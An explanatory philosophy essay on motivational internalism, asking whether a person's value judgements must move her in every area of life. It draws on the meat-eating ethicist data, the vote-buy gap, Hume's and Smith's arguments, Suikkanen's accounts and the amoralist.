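# Must an agent's value judgements influence everything it does?

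## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Most people who decide that something is wrong feel at least some pull away from doing it. Philosophers call this moral motivation. They disagree about whether the pull is part of the judgement, so that nobody could make the judgement without it, or is just very common among people. A narrower question within that old dispute is whether a person's judgements about what matters could move her in some parts of her life and not at all in others.

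Suppose someone sincerely says that eating meat is wrong and votes for animal welfare laws, but orders steak at dinner without any reluctance. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues begin their survey of the field, *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (2011), with a similar case. They write that people expect someone who judges that eating meat is wrong to avoid it, and start to doubt her sincerity if she shows no inclination to do so.

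Milder versions of her appear in real data. Schwitzgebel (2012), a philosopher who studies how ethics professors behave, reports that he and Josh Rust found that 60 per cent of ethicists called regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. But *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) reports no statistically significant differences in whether they had eaten mammal meat at their previous evening meal, with 37 per cent of the ethicists having done so, 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the rest.

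Judging it bad to eat meat is associated with strict vegetarianism. In *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, Schwitzgebel (2010) reports that 78 per cent of those who never ate mammal meat called eating it bad, against 32 per cent of those who sometimes did. But among those who did eat meat, opinion had little or no relation to how much they ate. These figures don't show how people felt when they chose their food, so we can't use them to distinguish a person who is wholly indifferent from one who wavers and gives in, which is an important difference.

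### What the two camps make of her

A value judgement is an agent's sincere verdict that something is good, bad, right, wrong or worth doing. It is a state of mind, so a politician who recites a verdict she doesn't hold has not made that judgement. Motivation is a state that inclines an agent towards an action, whether or not she performs it.

Motivational judgement internalism, or internalism for short, is the view that sincerely judging an action right or good necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalism is the view that judgement and motivation go together only contingently, for instance because most people also have a separate desire to do what is right. Externalists deny only that the connection is necessary. They can accept that moral judgements nearly always motivate and even, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* notes, that this may rest on deep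 features of human nature.

An internalist might reply that the meat-eater does have some motivation to skip the steak, but that it is too faint for her to notice. Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, describe internalists making this reply about people with severe depression. He might also deny that she really judges meat-eating wrong. R. M. Hare pointed out that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what others call wrong, and perhaps that is all she is doing. On this reading, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, as Dung stresses in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* An internalist can therefore accept that some people talk and eat exactly as she does, while denying that they judge eating meat to be wrong.

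Her votes make the inverted-commas reading awkward. Hare thought that when someone's behaviour conflicts with their moral talk, the behaviour is the better guide to what they think. Her behaviour is mixed evidence, since her ballot fits her words and her dinner order doesn't. And if the ballot is secret, it is hard to see why she would vote according to a judgement that only other people hold.

An internalist could also reply that the meat-eater hasn't made the relevant kind of judgement. Faraci and McPherson discuss only judgements of the form "I ought to perform action A", which they assume purport to settle what to do. They set aside other kinds, such as the judgement that corporal punishment is wrong, and a person might accept a general verdict like that without applying it to herself. Perhaps the meat-eater thinks that eating meat is wrong but has never concluded "I ought not to order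 this". Her case would then be compatible with internalism about first-person judgements, but it would be odd for someone who has thought about the subject enough to vote on it not to have drawn that conclusion. So that the case still tests internalism, suppose that she has drawn it and orders the steak anyway.

The externalist has much less to explain away. On this view, the meat-eater judges that eating meat is wrong, but whatever motivates her to act on that judgement when she votes (a wish to do right, say, or sympathy for animals as a group) is missing at the restaurant. She also differs from the amoralist, the standard character in this literature, who appears to make sincere moral judgements but is not moved by them at all. The meat-eater's judgement moves her in some situations, so an argument that complete amoralists are impossible would not show that she is impossible.

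### Some motivation, overriding motivation and action

Many internalists today claim only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. J. L. Mackie attributed a much stronger view to Plato, on which anyone who grasps the Form of the Good will pursue it whatever else she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected the idea that moral knowledge overrides every other motive.

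An agent can also have some motivation to do something and still not do it. Faraci and McPherson discuss Michael Smith's example, in which a friend persuades Smith that he should give to famine relief, and then a collector knocks at the door. If Smith keeps his money, people will want to know why. One good explanation is weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best to do. The usual form of internalism allows for this, because a weak-willed Smith still feels some inclination to give.

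The same goes for the steak example. The meat-eater is a problem for internalism only because she isn't reluctant, and she would be no problem if she had hesitated over the menu and then given in. So a record of what people do will rarely refute internalism by itself, and the view becomes very hard to test if an internalist can always appeal to a motivation too faint to notice.

Internalism about reasons, which philosophers associate above all with Bernard Williams, is a different thesis with a similar name. It says, roughly, that a consideration is a reason for someone to act only if it could move her, given her desires. Applied to the meat-eater, Williams's question is whether the suffering of cattle gives her any reason to order something else. The question about judgement is whether she must feel some inclination to order something else if she concludes that she ought to. Someone might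 answer yes to the first question and no to the second, thinking that the suffering gives the meat-eater a reason whatever she wants, but that she can recognise this and feel nothing. From here on, "internalism" means the view about judgements.

### Three places to weaken the claim

The strongest claim at issue, the unrestricted claim, is that a value judgement influences motivation in every domain where it bears on the agent's options. It covers every agent, every sincere judgement and every such domain. Any one of these three generalisations can be dropped while keeping the other two.

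Conditional internalists limit the connection between value judgement and motivation to people who meet some condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal. This allows for a depressed person who knows that she should help and can't care. Deferred internalists accept that a judgement may fail to motivate now if it is suitably related to motivation at other times or in other people. Neither view limits the areas of life in which judgements must motivate, so a conditional internalist could still hold that a rational person's judgements must influence every part of her life.

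Dropping "every domain" gives the restricted claim that the connection must hold in some domains but may be absent in others. If the meat-eater is rational and in good mental health, and nothing is wrong with her judgement, this is the change that would let an internalist describe her as she appears to be.

A domain is a class of cases, and it can be defined in three ways. One is by the subject judged: a man feels uncomfortable when he lies, but his equally firm judgements about animals never move him. Another is by the goal pursued, as with an investor whose ethics guide how she gives her money away but not how she makes it. The third is by the kind of action taken, such as voting or buying. These categories overlap, since ordering steak is a purchase and also serves the goal of having a nice dinner.

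Voting and buying differ on a large scale. In November 2018, 61 per cent of California's voters backed a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, while cage-free eggs made up only 14 per cent of the eggs people consumed. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, give these figures and a simple model of how the gap could arise. The model shows how easily one could mistake an outweighed motivation for a missing one.

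Say that each carton of caged-hen eggs sold bothers a shopper by an amount λ, measured in money, no matter who buys it. Caged eggs cost p₁ and cage-free eggs cost p₂, which is more. If she switches to cage-free, she pays the difference and prevents the sale of one caged carton, so switching is worth it to her only if

λ > p₂ − p₁.

A ban also costs her the difference, but it stops her own purchase and those of the N₁ other people who buy caged eggs. She should support it if

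λ > (p₂ − p₁) / (1 + N₁).

Suppose cage-free eggs cost two dollars more per carton and 999 other people buy caged eggs. She'll buy cage-free only if avoiding one caged carton is worth more than two dollars to her. But she'll vote for the ban if it's worth more than a fifth of a cent, because the ban would cost her the same two dollars and replace all 1,000 cartons. If it's worth ten cents, she'll buy caged eggs and vote to ban them. Her concern for hens is the same in both cases. In the shop the price outweighs it, which is compatible with the unrestricted claim.

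It is unclear whether the public-good explanation is right. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, the economist Lusk describes an experiment in which people bought snacks with real money and then voted on whether to ban the ones made with caged eggs. About 80 per cent of those who had chosen a caged-egg snack voted for the ban, so the gap exists within individuals and doesn't come from comparing voters with a different set of shoppers. But if the public-good explanation were correct, the gap should have been wider in groups of about fifty than in groups of about five, and it was wider in the small groups. This left Lusk and his co-authors with the possibility that people simply have different preferences when they shop and when they vote, which he admits is not very satisfying. Vukina and colleagues studied actual votes and purchases and found that the gap depends on the price difference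 and on how concern for animals varies among consumers, much as their model predicts.

The meat-eater could be either sort of person. We could find out by offering her a vegetarian dish that she likes as much as the steak, at the same price. Even a concern worth only ten cents to her should then lead her to choose the vegetarian dish. If she is still as likely to pick the steak, her judgement isn't influencing her choice.

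### The argument from Hume

Philosophers have mostly cared about all this because of what it might show about the nature of moral judgement. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued that morality moves people to act, that reason alone never does ("Reason itself is utterly impotent in this particular"), and that moral distinctions therefore can't come from reason. Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, examines a modern version by Russ Shafer-Landau, which runs roughly like this:

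1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an action right has some motivation to act accordingly.
2. Beliefs alone neither motivate nor produce any state that motivates.
3. Therefore moral judgements are not beliefs.

Line 2 is a strong form of the Humean theory of motivation, the view that beliefs alone cannot motivate and a desire is always needed. Faraci and McPherson explain the idea behind it with an analogy from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops for groceries from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If both lists include butter but there is none in the cart, the shopper should get some, whereas the detective should cross it off her list. Desires work like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's. On this picture, it would be bizarre if merely believing that there is butter in the cart moved anyone to put it there.

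People who accept both premises end up as non-cognitivists, who hold that a moral judgement is a desire-like state. Cognitivists, who think that moral judgements are beliefs, have to reject or weaken a premise. According to Björklund and colleagues, most of them reject line 1 and become externalists. Anti-Humeans such as Thomas Nagel and John McDowell reject line 2. They say that believing a promise is binding can be enough to move a person to keep it, or can produce the desire to keep it. Smith keeps the Humean theory and weakens line 1 so that it covers only practically rational agents.

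The argument also has weaknesses. Eggers points out that line 1 is a claim about the concept of a moral judgement, while line 2 reads like an observation about human psychology. If line 2 is only that, the argument shows only that moral judgements happen not to be beliefs, and non-cognitivists usually want to say more. There might also be hybrid states, "besires", that are both beliefs and desires. As Faraci and McPherson note, a cognitivist could accept line 1 and explain it by a desire everyone has to do what they ought, though it's not clear why every possible judge would have to have that desire.

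Retreating to the restricted claim would not solve the problem for cognitivists. If a moral judgement by its nature motivates in even one domain, and beliefs by themselves motivate in none, then the judgement is still something more than a belief. Eggers similarly argues that non-cognitivists never needed line 1 in its full strength, and that it's enough if moral judgements are potentially motivating. But non-cognitivists still have to explain why the motivation is present in some domains and not others. Someone who wants butter will normally want it in any shop that sells it, so if judging meat wrong is a kind of aversion to eating it, a non-cognitivist has to explain why the aversion is absent at dinner. An externalist can say that the motivation comes from a separate desire, which may be limited to certain domains.

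Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 41 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, 45 per cent favoured externalism and 17 per cent gave some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one). Among all 1,429 philosophers who answered, 41 per cent favoured internalism and 39 per cent externalism, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*. Only about 21 per cent of respondents in the same survey favoured non-cognitivism, so a good many internalists must reject part of Hume's argument. The question was only "internalism or externalism?", so a philosopher who thinks that judgements must motivate everyone and one who thinks so only of rational people would presumably have ticked the same box.

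## Ways in which a judgement can influence action

Two internalists can agree that judgements must motivate but disagree completely about how. Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, complains that "internalism" and "externalism" each cover a very broad family of views. He thinks the more important question is which psychological process links judgement to motivation, and he sorts the candidates into three types.

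Suppose a driver has scraped her neighbour's car while parking. The neighbour asks whether she did it, and the driver judges that she should tell the truth.

On the constitutive account (Suikkanen's Type A), being motivated to own up is at least part of judging that she should tell the truth. In the simplest version, making that judgement is the same thing as wanting to tell the truth. Theories that treat moral judgements as besires, single mental states that are both beliefs and desires, are also constitutive accounts.

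On the direct account (Type B), the judgement and the motivation are separate states, but the judgement can produce the motivation because of the kind of state it is. On Michael Smith's theory, for example, the driver believes, roughly, that a fully rational version of herself would want her to tell the truth. It would be incoherent to believe that without wanting to tell it, so if she tends towards coherence she will form the desire.

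On the assisted account (Type C), an agent's judgement can't motivate her without a further state. This might be a desire to do whatever she should, a desire to have the desires she thinks she should act on, or a specific disposition to form desires that match her judgements.

The direct and assisted accounts can be hard to tell apart, because most defenders of the direct account accept that the link between value judgements and desires can fail in someone who is depressed or irrational. The link then depends on the right conditions, which a critic could call assistance. Suikkanen's solution is to count an account as direct only if these conditions are general features of a person's mind, such as a tendency towards coherence among all her beliefs and desires. If a condition concerns only that link, the account is assisted.

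This matters for the meat-eater who votes for animal welfare and orders steak. If her beliefs and desires are as coherent at dinner as anywhere else, and only her judgement about meat fails to influence what she does, then she lacks something specific to the link between that judgement and her action, so the assisted account fits her better.

The claim that a value judgement must causally influence motivation fits the direct account best. On the constitutive account, the motivation is part of the judgement, and a state doesn't cause its own parts. The judgement could still cause the driver to own up, because the motivation it contains could. On the assisted account, the judgement can causally influence motivation but usually doesn't have to, since someone could make the judgement and lack the further state.

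### An evolutionary argument for the direct account

Suikkanen thinks that natural selection probably gave people a direct mechanism by which their judgements about what to do shape their motivation. Someone who is hungry, thirsty, tired and in danger can't deal with everything at once, and she does better if she can work out what she should do first and then wants to do it. Such judgements also help groups. Hunters have to find animals, chase them and release traps, but everyone would rather be on the traps. They can get food if they agree on who ought to do what and their motivations follow. Suikkanen therefore assumes that the ability to shape motivation through judgement is an adaptation, in which case some mechanism behind it must have evolved too.

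To work out which one, he borrows a method that Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson used to argue that people evolved to be genuinely altruistic. The method compares possible mechanisms by whether they were available for selection to act on, how much energy they use and how reliably they work. For instance, certain marine bacteria must avoid oxygen. They could detect either oxygen itself or depth, since deeper water contains less oxygen. If each detector is equally good at detecting its own target, the two work equally well when depth and oxygen are perfectly correlated, and the oxygen detector works better when they aren't.

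Suikkanen sees no difference in availability or energy use between the direct and assisted mechanisms, because both rely on ordinary beliefs and desires. He therefore compares them on reliability, and gives two reasons why the direct mechanism should do better.

A helping desire has to be strong. The driver wants to keep her money and stay on good terms with her neighbour, and a weak desire to do what she should won't overcome those desires. Natural selection would have had to give nearly everyone a helping desire that stays strong for life, yet even hunger and thirst vary a lot in strength.

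The other is that people don't always connect their thoughts. A business owner may know that his sales have fallen for three months, and that most businesses in that position fail, without concluding that his own is likely to. Similarly, the driver might never connect her judgement with her general desire to do what she should, especially when acting on the judgement would be unpleasant. A direct mechanism doesn't require this connection, because it involves no second desire.

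The premise about reliability is the weakest part of this argument. Suikkanen himself says there is no reason in advance to think direct mechanisms are more reliable, so whether they are depends on the details.

The direct mechanism is more reliable than the assisted one if the driver's tendency towards coherence is equally strong in both cases. Suppose that tendency produces the right desire 90 per cent of the time, and a suitable helping desire is in place 90 per cent of the time. The direct mechanism needs only the first, so it works 90 per cent of the time. The assisted one needs both, so it works 81 per cent of the time if the two are independent. But the tendency may be stronger when there is a helping desire, because wanting something and not wanting the means to it is plainly incoherent. It is less clear that judging "I should tell the truth" and not wanting to is incoherent, and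 Suikkanen mentions a worry that T. M. Scanlon, who defends a version of the direct account, simply asserts that it is. If the tendency produced the right desire 95 per cent of the time with a helping desire and 80 per cent without one, the assisted mechanism would be more reliable, working 85.5 per cent of the time.

The point about strength also applies to Suikkanen's account. If a weak helping desire can't overcome the driver's wish to lie, it's hard to see how a weak tendency towards coherence could. Suikkanen could answer that people need a strong tendency towards coherence anyway, for all their other planning. But Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, argues that the desire to have the right desires is part of being rational. If so, all rational people have it, and much of the supposed gap in reliability disappears. The worry about keeping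 thoughts apart also doesn't apply to the version of the assisted account that relies on a specific disposition, because that version has no second desire either.

In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich finds none of Sober and Wilson's original arguments convincing. Suikkanen replies that Stich's objections concern the dispute over egoism, not the general method. He still presents his own argument as only modest new evidence and limits it to general concepts such as "ought" and "good", excluding specifically moral ones.

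Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people probably have a mechanism linking judgement to motivation, and beings with a different history might make judgements without one. It also gives us little reason to expect the link to be equally reliable for all judgements, since it was useful for planning and cooperation. Our ancestors could have had enough to eat even if their judgements about the treatment of cattle had failed to motivate them.

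### Tendencies that can be blocked

A constitutive mechanism would be the most reliable, because nobody could make the judgement without being motivated. Suikkanen rejects it because he thinks people can make the judgement and still lack the motivation. He quotes Alfred Mele's example of a woman whose husband and children have died in a plane crash. She has helped her ailing uncle for years and still believes that she is required to, but her depression has left her with no motivation to help him.

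One reply is that her judgement still tends to motivate her but depression blocks the tendency, just as a glass is still fragile when it is packed in foam. Some non-cognitivists say this about moral judgements, taking a desire to be something that normally produces motivation but sometimes fails to. Suikkanen points out that this moves them to the direct account, because it treats the judgement and the motivation it produces as two different things. Vahid uses a dispositional reading to defend internalism without restrictions, arguing that the supposed counterexamples are what we should expect from the way dispositions behave in general.

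On the dispositional reading, a judgement could tend to motivate without ever doing so, just as a fragile glass kept in its box may never break. For this reading to be informative, its defenders must say what can block the tendency without simply pointing to the missing motivation. Depression is a good candidate because it affects much more than moral motivation. Citing "whatever stops her judgement about meat from moving her at dinner" would not help, because defenders could use a phrase like that to explain away any counterexample.

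### Changing only the judgement

Woodward's (2007) definition of causation, in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, provides a test for influence that doesn't depend on any theory of judgement. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X alone would change Y, for at least some values of the other variables. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. For example, barometer readings and storms go together because air pressure affects both, but the readings don't cause storms, since moving the needle by hand wouldn't produce one.

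To apply the test to a judgement, we change the person's judgement, hold fixed everything it doesn't affect, and see whether her motivation or choice changes. If we held its effects fixed too, we would prevent any change in motivation that we want to observe. Showing someone a film about slaughterhouses would be a poor intervention, because it might not only convince her that eating meat is wrong but also disgust her, and the disgust alone could put her off steak.

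On the constitutive account, this test can't show whether judgement causes motivation, because the two aren't separate variables. On the other two accounts it can, but a positive result wouldn't show which of them is right. To find that out, we'd have to remove any desire the agent has to do what she should, along with any other state that helps the judgement motivate her, and then change the judgement. If her motivation still changed, the judgement can affect it without those states.

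Nobody can run this test cleanly on a real person. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that psychological interventions are likely to change several things at once, and that holding other possible causes fixed seems realistic only for groups. The test is mainly useful for stating exactly what we mean by influence. It also has to cover more than one situation, because on a particular occasion a judgement might not come to mind, or might make too little difference to change the choice.

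### A small weight and a zero weight

Suppose an agent gives each option a score:

score = m + w × h

Here m is the number of dollars she gains, h is the number of units of harm she avoids, and w is how many dollars each unit counts for. w is 0.10 if she judges that the harm matters and zero if she doesn't. She always takes the option with the higher score. She can take ten dollars and cause one unit of harm, which scores 10.00 whatever w is, or take less money and avoid the harm.

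| Pay for the harmless option | Its score if w = 0 | Its score if w = 0.10 | Her choice if w = 0 | Her choice if w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.95 | 9.95 | 10.05 | harmful | harmless |
| $9.50 | 9.50 | 9.60 | harmful | harmful |
| $5.00 | 5.00 | 5.10 | harmful | harmful |

Her judgement adds ten cents to the harmless option's score in every row, but it changes her choice only in the first, where the two options are nearly tied. In general, she avoids the harm only if w × h is more than the money she gives up by doing so. If the money at stake were equally likely to be any amount from zero to ten dollars, the judgement would change about one choice in a hundred. With a weight of zero, the harm never changes her choice, even when the options are exactly tied.

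What counts as a near-tie depends on how much harm is at stake. If the harmful option caused 200 units of harm, a weight of 0.10 would make avoiding it worth twenty dollars, so she'd give up all ten dollars to avoid it. A weight of zero would still have no effect on her choice.

If we read the score as the strength of her motivation, her judgement influences her motivation in all these choices but her action in very few. The influence on her motivation is enough for the unrestricted claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that views about moral motivation generally take no position on exactly how strong that motivation is, so a weight of a thousandth of a cent would also be enough.

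Psychologists use a similar formula for real choices between money and electric shocks. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* gives a simple version:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Δm is the extra money on offer, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the relative weight of the shocks. The extra shocks are worth accepting if the extra money per shock is more than κ / (1 − κ). A κ of one eleventh corresponds to a weight of 0.10 in the example. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, a version of this model that also allows for loss aversion correctly predicted 84 per cent of choices in one study and 85 per cent in another. Someone whose κ for other people is zero will accept any number of shocks to a stranger in exchange for more profit.

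Real people are also less consistent than the agent in the table. The oxytocin study handles this by turning differences in value into probabilities with an S-shaped curve. Suppose we do the same for the table and give the agent a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−D))

of choosing the harmless option, where D is its score minus the harmful option's score. When avoiding the harm costs fifty cents, her judgement raises that probability from 37.8 to 40.1 per cent. When it costs five dollars, the probability goes from 0.67 to 0.74 per cent. The small weight now has some effect on every choice, but it would take an enormous number of trials to detect it in the five-dollar case.

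We can at least set an upper limit on the weight. If an agent who reliably follows her scores won't pay one cent to avoid a unit of harm, she values avoiding it at no more than a cent. Such choices can show that the weight is too small to matter for most purposes, but not that it is exactly zero.

### Weakness of will

The agent in the table may think that avoiding the harm is worth only ten cents. If so, she does what she judges best every time and isn't weak-willed.

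Weakness of will requires a gap between an agent's judgement and her motivation. Suppose she judges that avoiding a harm is worth five dollars, but it motivates her only as much as ten cents would. She can have nine dollars without the harm or ten dollars with it. She values the harmless option at fourteen dollars and the other at ten, but the harmless option motivates her only as much as $9.10 would, so she takes the ten dollars. Her judgement influenced her motivation, but too weakly to change her choice.

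Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, calls this weakness of will with respect to action. He distinguishes it from weakness of will with respect to motivation, where someone sincerely judges an option best but isn't moved towards it at all. He says this second kind amounts to amoralism.

He doubts that anyone has shown a clear case of such complete indifference. We could ask people whether they felt any motivation, but they often misunderstand their own minds and may not want to admit to motives that look bad. Experimenters usually measure motivation by how fast, how hard or how persistently people do something, which is little use for showing that a person who does nothing has no motivation at all.

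This is a fair warning, but it sets a very high standard of evidence, and Milevski doesn't seem to apply that standard to pain. He accepts that people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows damage to a part of the brain called the posterior insula, feel pain and are completely indifferent to it. The evidence is largely behavioural. They don't react to painful stimuli in the usual ways, they tolerate more pain than other people, and they typically smile or laugh during the tests. If evidence like that can establish indifference to pain, then when a person cheerfully ignores her own moral judgement, and following it would have required no sacrifice, her behaviour should be some evidence that she is indifferent to it.

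*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on people who condemn what they do themselves. Sixty-one participants chose between more money with more shocks for a stranger and less money with fewer shocks. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it was to pick the more harmful option in the same set of choices, without being told they had faced them before. Participants got a high hypocrisy score if they assigned a lot of blame for choices they were likely to make themselves. In a separate task, participants could squeeze a handle to earn money, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a different stranger.

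People with higher hypocrisy scores were less willing to squeeze for the stranger than for themselves, and squeezed less hard for the stranger even when they had chosen to help. But participants helped on many trials whatever their score. Once they had chosen to squeeze, they reached the required force an average of 96.9 per cent of the time for the stranger and 98.3 per cent of the time for themselves. An earlier study also found that people with higher hypocrisy scores felt more conflict and guilt while making the choices about shocks.

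The judgements seem to have had some influence, but less than other motives did. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers measured people's judgements and didn't change them. Some participants might have felt guilty about hurting someone, whatever they thought about blame.

### Seeming wrong and being judged wrong

The discussion so far has treated a judgement as one kind of state. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, thinks that there are two kinds of moral thought, intuition and belief, and that internalists and externalists are each right about one of them. He compares them to the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two lines with arrowheads look unequal even to people who know that they're the same length. Similarly, an action can seem wrong to someone who believes that it's right.

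Kauppinen uses the term "moral intuition" for an act's seeming right or wrong to someone. He argues that an intuition consists of an emotion, such as anger or guilt, and so, unlike a moral belief, motivates by its nature. His best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Kauppinen guesses that turning Jim in doesn't seem right to Huck.

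Beliefs can still accompany motivation in several ways. Often an intuition produces both. A rational person who fully understands what it means to say that she ought to do something will be motivated by believing it, and this is close to the direct account. Someone who understands this less fully will need either an intuition or a desire to do what's right, and if she has neither, she can be unmotivated without being irrational.

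Kauppinen's distinction would offer a simple explanation of the meat-eater. Perhaps she accepted an argument that eating meat is wrong, but a steak on a menu has never seemed wrong to her. Campaign pictures might make factory farming seem wrong to her just before she votes. Her belief would then be the same when she orders and when she votes, and the intuition, rather than the belief, would move her.

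An obvious objection is that people can have moral intuitions without feeling anything. After considering many variations on whether it's wrong to kill one person with a runaway trolley to save five, most people can probably still tell which options seem wrong to them without feeling any anger or guilt. Kauppinen gives two replies. One is that the emotion is there but very calm, which is hard to check for the same reason that very faint motivations are. The other is that the person has only an inclination to believe that the act is wrong, which comes from her tendency to feel anger or guilt in similar cases. He calls this inclination an "intuitive attraction" and doesn't count it as a full intuition.

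The second reply is more plausible, but it concedes a lot. It allows that an act can strike someone as wrong, in the ordinary sense, when nothing in her state of mind at that moment has to motivate her. Kauppinen can still say that all genuine intuitions motivate, but partly because he doesn't count states that need not motivate as intuitions. The meat-eater might be in such a state every time she looks at a menu.

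## Whether value judgements must motivate at all

The restricted claim assumes that value judgements must motivate in at least some domains, which externalists deny. The best-known argument against externalists comes from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) and starts with someone who changes her mind about how to vote.

### Smith's argument and the charge of fetishism

A woman has always voted for the libertarian party. A friend argues with her until she agrees that it would be right to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will now want to vote for them. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, rejects Smith's argument but sets it out carefully. It goes roughly like this:

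1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her moral judgement, her motivation reliably changes to match.
2. If externalism is true, the new judgement doesn't guarantee the new motivation, so one of her desires must explain why it reliably appears.
3. Only a standing desire to do whatever is right could explain it.
4. Good people don't get their moral motivation from that desire. Someone who does is making a fetish of morality.
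5. So externalists can't explain how good people are motivated.

Step 3 looks plausible because the voter's old desire to vote libertarian can't make her want to vote for someone else.

Step 4 relies on a distinction between two ways of wanting to do what is right. Someone who wants it *de dicto* wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who wants it *de re* wants to do a particular thing that is right, such as visiting a sick friend, because of what makes it right. Smith imagines a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who wants to save his wife only because he believes it's right. She might well be hurt to learn this, since he would have wanted to save the stranger if he had thought that was right.

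Smith's own explanation is that anyone who judges an action right is motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. Since the voter is rational and strong-willed, her motivation changes with her judgement, and she can care directly about whatever makes the social democrats the better choice.

Lillehammer attacks step 4. He points out that the man with the drowning wife hasn't changed his mind, so his case tells us little about people who have. Suppose someone has always thought morality undemanding and now concludes that he must give up everything he owns, perhaps even his life. If only a general wish to do right gets him to do it, we could forgive him for not yet wanting the sacrifice for its own sake. Lillehammer also describes a woman who is tired of her husband and meets someone charming at a party. For the moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she judges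 that an affair would be wrong, and her wish to do right stops her. His third example is a father who turns in his murderer son, knowing that the son will be executed. It would be strange to think less of the father because he had no direct desire to send his son to his death.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, another externalist, also rejects step 4. A person can both want to be moral and care about other people for their own sake, and the first desire may prompt the second.

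*Why de dicto desires are fetishistic* defends Smith's charge with R. Jay Wallace's definition, on which having a fetish means giving interest and attention to something that doesn't deserve it. The definition fits the man who needs a moral theory before he wants to save his wife, but it fits the woman at the party poorly, because her wish to do right is all that keeps her from hurting her husband.

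David Copp and Jamie Dreier dispute step 3. Copp suggests that good people may simply be disposed to form a direct desire to do whatever they come to judge right. The voter would then want a social democratic government for the sake of the people it would help, rather than as a means to doing right. Dreier suggests that the voter might have a second-order desire to want the right things, which leads her to acquire the direct desire. Both are versions of what Suikkanen calls the assisted account.

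An internalist could complain that Copp's disposition only redescribes what he was trying to explain. Lillehammer answers that externalists needn't explain it more deeply. Perhaps we just don't call people good and strong-willed unless their motivation follows their judgements. Similarly, good drivers reliably brake at red lights because we don't call people good drivers unless they do. It doesn't follow that seeing a red light necessarily brings some inclination to brake.

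These replies are enough to block Smith's argument, but some of them don't explain the meat-eater's case. If a general desire to do whatever is right made her vote as she did, it should also make her at least a little reluctant to order the steak, since she judges that she ought not to. Lillehammer mentions a possibility that fits her case better, which is that people care about their families, their own survival and the welfare of other creatures without deriving these concerns from a desire to do right. Separate concerns like these could easily leave some of a person's value judgements without any matching motivation.

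### The amoralist

David Brink objects to internalism by asking us to imagine an amoralist who has complete command of moral language and accepts that certain things are wrong, but has no motivation to avoid them. If we can coherently imagine such a person, judging something wrong can't by itself entail any motivation to avoid it. Ferreira (2025) defends this objection in *O debate sobre motivação no realismo moral naturalista não reducionista*.

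In Svavarsdóttir's more detailed version, Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger who faces political persecution. She meets Patrick, who could help someone in the same situation without any apparent risk. When she appeals to his compassion, he says he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. She then argues that he has a moral obligation to help. He readily agrees but still can't be bothered. She points out that helping would be almost no trouble, and he replies that the trouble isn't the issue. Afterwards he shows no regret.

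Patrick might be insincere, he might not understand what he is agreeing to, or he might have some motivation that is too weak to notice. He might also mean what he says and not care. According to Björklund and colleagues, Svavarsdóttir argues that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to rule out one of these explanations, and internalists want to rule out the last.

In *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, Eggers (2015) doubts that stories of this kind show an absence of motivation, since, as Milevski also warns, a motive outweighed by others can be hard to detect. This is a good reason to be cautious about claiming that a real person is like Patrick. But Svavarsdóttir only needs Patrick to be conceivable, so she can stipulate that he has no motivation at all. Eggers thinks this stipulation will seem plausible only to people who are already externalists. If so, it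 would help to know what is wrong with Patrick's judgement other than that it doesn't motivate him.

Suppose Patrick says that it is wrong not to help, but has no motivation to help. Hare's inverted-commas reply is that Patrick means only that other people would call it wrong. Some people do talk like that, but not everyone who seems to be an amoralist can be doing so. Suppose instead that Patrick lives among people who all see nothing wrong with eating meat. He works out for himself that it is wrong, defends this conclusion against every one of them, and eats meat with complete indifference. When he calls eating meat wrong, he can't be reporting what the people around him think.

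Smith says that amoralists try to make moral judgements but fail. He compares them to a blind person who can reliably tell the colours of objects by some other means, such as touch. He argues that if we can deny that the blind person really makes colour judgements, we can deny that Patrick really makes moral ones. Ferreira replies that the internalist is assuming what he set out to prove, since Patrick lacks nothing except motivation. Smith could make much the same charge against Brink. The comparison makes the internalist's position intelligible, but someone who thinks the blind person does have colour concepts will have no reason to treat Patrick differently.

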